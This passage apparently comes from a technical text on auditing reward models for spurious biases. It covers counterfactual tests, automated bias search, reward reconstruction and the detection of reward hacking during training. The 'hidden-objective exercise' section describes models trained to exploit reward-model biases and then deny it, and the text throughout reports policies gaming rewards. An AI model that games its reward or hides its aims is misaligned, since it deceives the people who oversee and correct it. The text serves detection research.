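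This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. The researchers fixed the list and then tested it on new prompts. To count as confirmed, a bias had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters, and ten of the 17 did so for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven had passed an earlier validation on held-out prompts, which shows why a final test on fresh data is worth running.

The most surprising bias was a preference for three spaces between words, which the search found in questions about politics. It began with a typing error in one sampled answer.

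| Round | Candidate | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A few spelling or typing mistakes | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Words written twice | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal from word to word | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces after each word | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model gave the first two candidates low scores, so a search that kept only the highest-scoring candidates at each step would have lost this line of candidates. They probably survived because the search also selected for low scores from the judge, and few other candidates scored lower. The reward model also scored triple-spaced text higher on most, but not all, conversational topics.

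The search found a second bias when users asked about plausible events that had never happened. The reward model favoured answers containing a short invented quotation from a named official. In one example, the original answer said that it could not provide information about a newspaper, and the rewrite added a denial from a fictitious editor. The researchers suspected a broader preference, so they wrote a new attribute covering any specific but false details about the event. Its bias strength was 2.52, and the judge preferred the version with the false details in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with a lead of 2.52, the reward model predicts a 93% probability that raters will choose the version with the false details.

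Invented details are also much more likely than triple spacing to reach a policy. At β = 0.5, triple spacing's reward lead of 0.41 multiplies an answer's odds by 2.3, so a policy that almost never uses triple spacing would still use it extremely rarely. The lead of 2.52 for invented details multiplies the odds by about 150, and language models already invent details. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, but they consider them worth knowing because it is hard to predict which will appear.

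The evidence that repeated mutation helps is limited. The researchers compared three versions of the search, each testing 320 candidates, and the version with the most rounds found the most biases and the strongest ones. They ran each version only once.

They also tested whether the first step can find a known bias. They planted preferences for opening with a word such as "Sure", for headings and for lists. The language model often suggested the right feature even when random noise hid most of its effect on the rewards. Success depended more on how common the feature was in the sampled answers than on the noise, and was highest when many answers had the feature and many did not. At this step, the model cannot suggest a feature that is absent from every sample, although a later mutation may reach it, as happened with triple spacing.

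### Explaining individual scores

Another approach is to take a single comparison and look for the reasons one answer scored higher. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to suggest such reasons, for example that a behaviour is more pronounced in the winning answer. They test each reason by having a rewriter add the behaviour to the losing answer, whose reward should rise, and remove it from the winning answer, whose reward should fall. They then train the language model further, using reasons that pass both tests as preferred examples and an equal number that fail at least one as rejected examples.

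Across three reward models, this training raised the share of reasons that passed both tests from 25–40% to 38–48%. The share for GPT-4o, without special training, was 35–38%. Most of the trained explainer's reasons still failed at least one test, so they are better treated as candidates for a counterfactual test than as findings. He, Wu and colleagues used them this way. They collected reasons that seemed unrelated to quality, then built new training pairs in which the worse answer had the suspicious feature.

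### Reading a reward model's features

These tests need only a reward model's scores, but auditors can also examine the model's internal state with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that represents the state as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. People can then try to work out what each feature means from the texts that activate it.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model. They trained the autoencoder on general text, attached it halfway through a language model, discarded the later layers and fitted a weight for each feature to preference data. The reward is

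z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + ... ,

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its weight. For a model whose internal state has 4,096 numbers, their settings give 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. An auditor can therefore list exactly which features produced a score. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of the features, and one with a positive weight responded to calculations and programming. Changing the weights of safety-related features shifted the rewards on the intended data and left other rewards almost unchanged.

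A positive weight on a feature for calculations may be harmless. If two answers to a maths question activate the feature equally, its contribution cancels when a policy compares them. The weight matters only if an answer can score higher by including unnecessary calculations. The feature descriptions are also guesses based on examples, so an auditor still has to edit an answer and check whether the score changes as expected. The approach remains unproven for ordinary reward models. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy looked for undesirable autoencoder features that raised the reward and had little success, though they think the idea deserves more work.

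### Reconstructing a reward from a trained policy

An outside auditor may have access to a trained language model and its starting version but not to the reward. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes it possible to work backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

R = β × log(probability under trained policy / probability under starting policy) + a constant for each prompt.

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this reward by training a network to pick out the trained policy's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the starting policy. This is nearly the task of an imitation discriminator, with the trained policy as the expert.

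The reconstruction method was tested on policies trained with five known reward models. The reconstructed rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals and agreed with them on 84% to 88% of pairs. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards behaved much like the original policies, and GPT-4 preferred the new policies' answers in 46% to 49% of comparisons.

A sparse autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into features. Beigi and colleagues flag a feature if its average contribution on known examples of reward hacking is more than two standard deviations above normal. They flagged 22 features for a policy with a length bias. Based on GPT-4o's descriptions, these features covered wordiness, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The combined contribution of the flagged features ranked a hacked answer above a normal one 88% of the time, compared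 with 79% for a simple rule designed for the length bias, which is a modest gain for such an elaborate procedure.

The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so auditors must already know what kind of fault to look for. It recovers whatever distinguishes the trained policy from the starting one. The reconstruction would therefore miss any flaw in the original reward that the policy never learned to exploit, and it would describe the wrong goal if the policy had misgeneralized from a correct reward. Beigi and colleagues claim only to explain the change in behaviour, since many rewards can lead to the same policy.

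### Putting the reward under optimisation

Best-of-N selection is the least compute-intensive way to see how a reward would change a policy. The auditor applies it to the policy the developers plan to train and measures how the quality and features of the chosen answers change as N increases. The optimization pressure is mild, since choosing the best of N answers moves the policy by about log N − (N − 1)/N nats of KL divergence, which is 3.2 nats for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The method can also only select from answers that the starting policy already writes.

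A short RL run can go further, but it may end before the fault appears. Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments with planted cues in rubric rewards show how much the delay can vary. Because the researchers added the bonus themselves, they could compare the full reward with the clean reward at every step. Wang, Hao and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which two smoothed measurements both exceed a threshold:

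- the average gap between the full reward and the clean reward
- the share of high-scoring answers that contain the planted cue

Neither threshold has an obviously correct value, so they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result. The table compares these onsets with estimates from their detection agent, a language model that searches the training logs for signs of hacking.

| Task | Planted cue | Onset (step) | Agent's estimate |
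|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessings | 68 | 75 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 86 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 | 132 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 301 | 383 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 454 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 482 |

A test run of 100 steps would have revealed two of the six faults, and one of 60 steps would have revealed none. Once hacking began, the cue usually spread quickly, becoming at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it took longer to learn. The policy could produce that format only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other cues.

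The agent received only the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores. It compared answers from early and late in training, formed a hypothesis about what had changed and narrowed down when the change began. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and giving them the scores did not help. General coding agents detected hacking in all six runs but were less accurate about when it began. Every run contained hacking, so the comparison does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The researchers also planted only one cue at a time, while a real reward may have several faults.

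A poorly chosen final evaluation can hide the damage. On a strict instruction-following test, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7, while a policy trained without the planted bonus scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge favored some of the habits that the planted bonus had encouraged.

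### A feature that nobody was tracking

An auditor can measure length, confidence and sycophancy in every run and still miss the feature that changes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from the development of ChatGPT. Mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A safety researcher who had noticed a few asked to include the word in a check of verbal habits, but the increase did not seem alarming until the habit grew in later models.

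Mentions of goblins were concentrated in answers written in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was the first clue to their cause. These answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared training answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

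A playful answer is more likely to mention a goblin and may also earn more reward for its tone, so comparing these answers doesn't separate the effect of the word from that of the style. Counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the creature named in each metaphor, would separate them. The comparison still showed which of several rewards to investigate, and it used data that the training run had already produced.

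The habit of mentioning goblins also spread to answers where the reward didn't apply. As mentions became more common under the Nerdy personality, they increased by almost the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI suggests that later training on model-written answers reinforced the habit. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so developers had to add an instruction to suppress the mentions. Auditing the reward during training might have taken less work than these fixes.

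To find spurious features that aren't already on a list, auditors can rank words and phrases by how much more often the trained policy uses them than the starting policy does, then read the answers containing those that increased most. *Diff Mining* (2026) automates a similar comparison using the scores that two versions of a model give to possible next words.

### The hidden-objective exercise

*Diff Mining* includes a test on a model that researchers had trained to conceal its aims. The design comes from a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, in which four teams of people had to discover a language model's hidden objective, which was to exploit supposed biases of reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training and repeat it with an open model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

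The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to act on most of these biases, and finally to deny doing so. The replicated model also exploited the biases withheld from the second stage, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, beyond the specific habits it had practised.

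Marks and colleagues found that indirect prompts could reveal some of what the model was hiding. Information about the biases appeared in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it completed a description of an assistant that behaved strangely. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, methods from the auditing game later informed audits of Anthropic's production models.

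The replicated model was harder to question. An automated interviewer often got it to confess before the final stage but almost never afterwards, when the two indirect methods also failed. A sparse autoencoder was more promising. One feature was active both when the model exploited several different biases and when it read the synthetic documents. However, the feature also responded to chemistry and technology in ordinary text, and the researchers did not run a new game to test whether it would have helped a team. *Diff Mining* gave more specific clues to individual biases. It highlighted words including "Kotlin", a programming language that one of the false claims concerned, and "chocolate", while "AI" pointed to the theme that connected the biases.

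An audit can fail even when its tools expose the hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an automated investigator on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Using ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in about 37% of the models. An attempt counted as a success if at least one of ten guesses was correct. The best tools, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to just over 50%. Some tools reliably exposed a behaviour when the researchers ran them separately, but did not help the investigator because it stopped using them too soon, followed false leads or saw the right behaviour without recognising its importance.

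These exercises do not measure how well anyone can find real faults in a reward, because they audit a policy and most of the biases in the game were fictional. Auditing the reward directly avoids the problem of concealment, since a standard reward model scores any answer the auditor submits and has not been trained to hide what it rewards. Once a policy has learned from the reward, the auditor may have to deal with denials in the policy's answers as well as the original fault.

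A policy may do what its reward favours for reasons other than the reward. OpenAI's alignment researchers give the example of a model that starts writing list comprehensions, a compact form of Python code, after training on documents that claim its grader rewards them. The model may be seeking the reward, but it may also have inferred that users like such code, or the documents may simply have prompted the idea. The researchers therefore set what the grader supposedly rewards against what the user or developer wants, and see which the model follows.

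### Discriminators and robot rewards

For an imitation discriminator, the simplest test is whether it can distinguish expert from agent on frames with no task content. TRAIL's constraining sets are suitable, as are recordings of an empty workspace in both settings. The auditor should compare rewards, because classification accuracy can miss a difference. Suppose D is 0.9 on the expert's empty frames and 0.6 on the agent's. The discriminator labels all of them "expert", so its accuracy is 50%, which looks like guessing. But the rewards are 2.30 and 0.92, a gap unrelated to the task.

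A second test uses new demonstrations by the same expert. In the block experiments, this test exposed memorised layouts, but it would miss a difference in the gripper's colour. Both tests need to be repeated during training because the discriminator keeps changing. A rising reward gap on empty frames would be an early sign that the discriminator was relying less on the task and more on the scene, just as the gap between full and clean reward marks the onset of hacking in a language model.

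Counterfactual pairs are easier to make in a simulator than in text. The auditor can recolour a gripper or swap two cubes, and the simulator renders the rest of the image with the same physics, so there is no rewriter to correct for. Edited photographs from a real robot are less exact, but extending the double rewrite, which Reber and colleagues developed for text, may help. An auditor could change the background, change it back and compare the two edited images, so that both contain marks of editing.

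An auditor can judge the size of an effect only by comparing it with the reward for doing the task. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, Robometer's average scores for opening the correct drawer and the wrong one differed by only 0.03. A background change that moved the score by 0.05 would be small on a scale from 0 to 1, but larger than that difference.

Tests under optimisation also apply to robot rewards. The auditor can freeze a reward fitted to comparisons and train a new policy on it from scratch, as McKinney and colleagues did. Saliency maps can help the auditor choose which inputs to vary, and EPIC can measure the learned reward's distance from a known true reward in simulation. Reconstructing the reward from behaviour is less promising without further work. Beigi and colleagues tested their method only on language models, where both sets of answers have the same format. With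 robot video, a network trained to distinguish two policies could use any difference between the recordings, as imitation discriminators do.

### An order for the tests

The cheap tests should come first, because they can rule out a bad reward before anyone pays for a training run.

1. Decide what stands in for the true reward. Check the judge on pairs whose correct order is known, including pairs in which the better answer has the suspicious feature.
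2. Measure held-out accuracy separately for each type of mistake, such as acting on the wrong object or giving a fluent wrong answer. Reject rewards that fail on common or costly ones.
3. Run counterfactual tests for known features on each important kind of prompt or scene. Use several rewriters, and compare two rewritten versions where possible.
4. Search for features that are not on the list, using an automated search or an explainer, and confirm the results on fresh data.
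5. Apply best-of-N selection to the policy that will be trained, then do a trial RL run. Measure true quality, the known features and the words or behaviours that have changed most.
6. If the reward and the policy were trained together, freeze the reward and train a new policy on it.
7. Continue the measurements during the full run, and save earlier versions of the policy. After any correction to the reward, repeat the tests from step 3, since another feature may have taken over.

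A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. If rewriters from several companies add false details and the reward rises by 2.52 on average, the reward has a fault that needs fixing. An average change close to zero rules out only a large average effect of that attribute on those prompts. The reward might still, for example, favour long essays and penalise long proofs, with the two effects cancelling.

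Passing the optimisation tests is stronger evidence, but only for the starting policy, KL penalty strength and training length tested. Scores on a fixed audit distribution cannot extend the result to another policy, for the reasons Lamparth and colleagues proved.

Rare behaviour is the hardest to rule out. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who reads 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. But if the learned reward scores that answer 5 points higher than the others, the best policy at β = 0.5 gives it 69% of the time.
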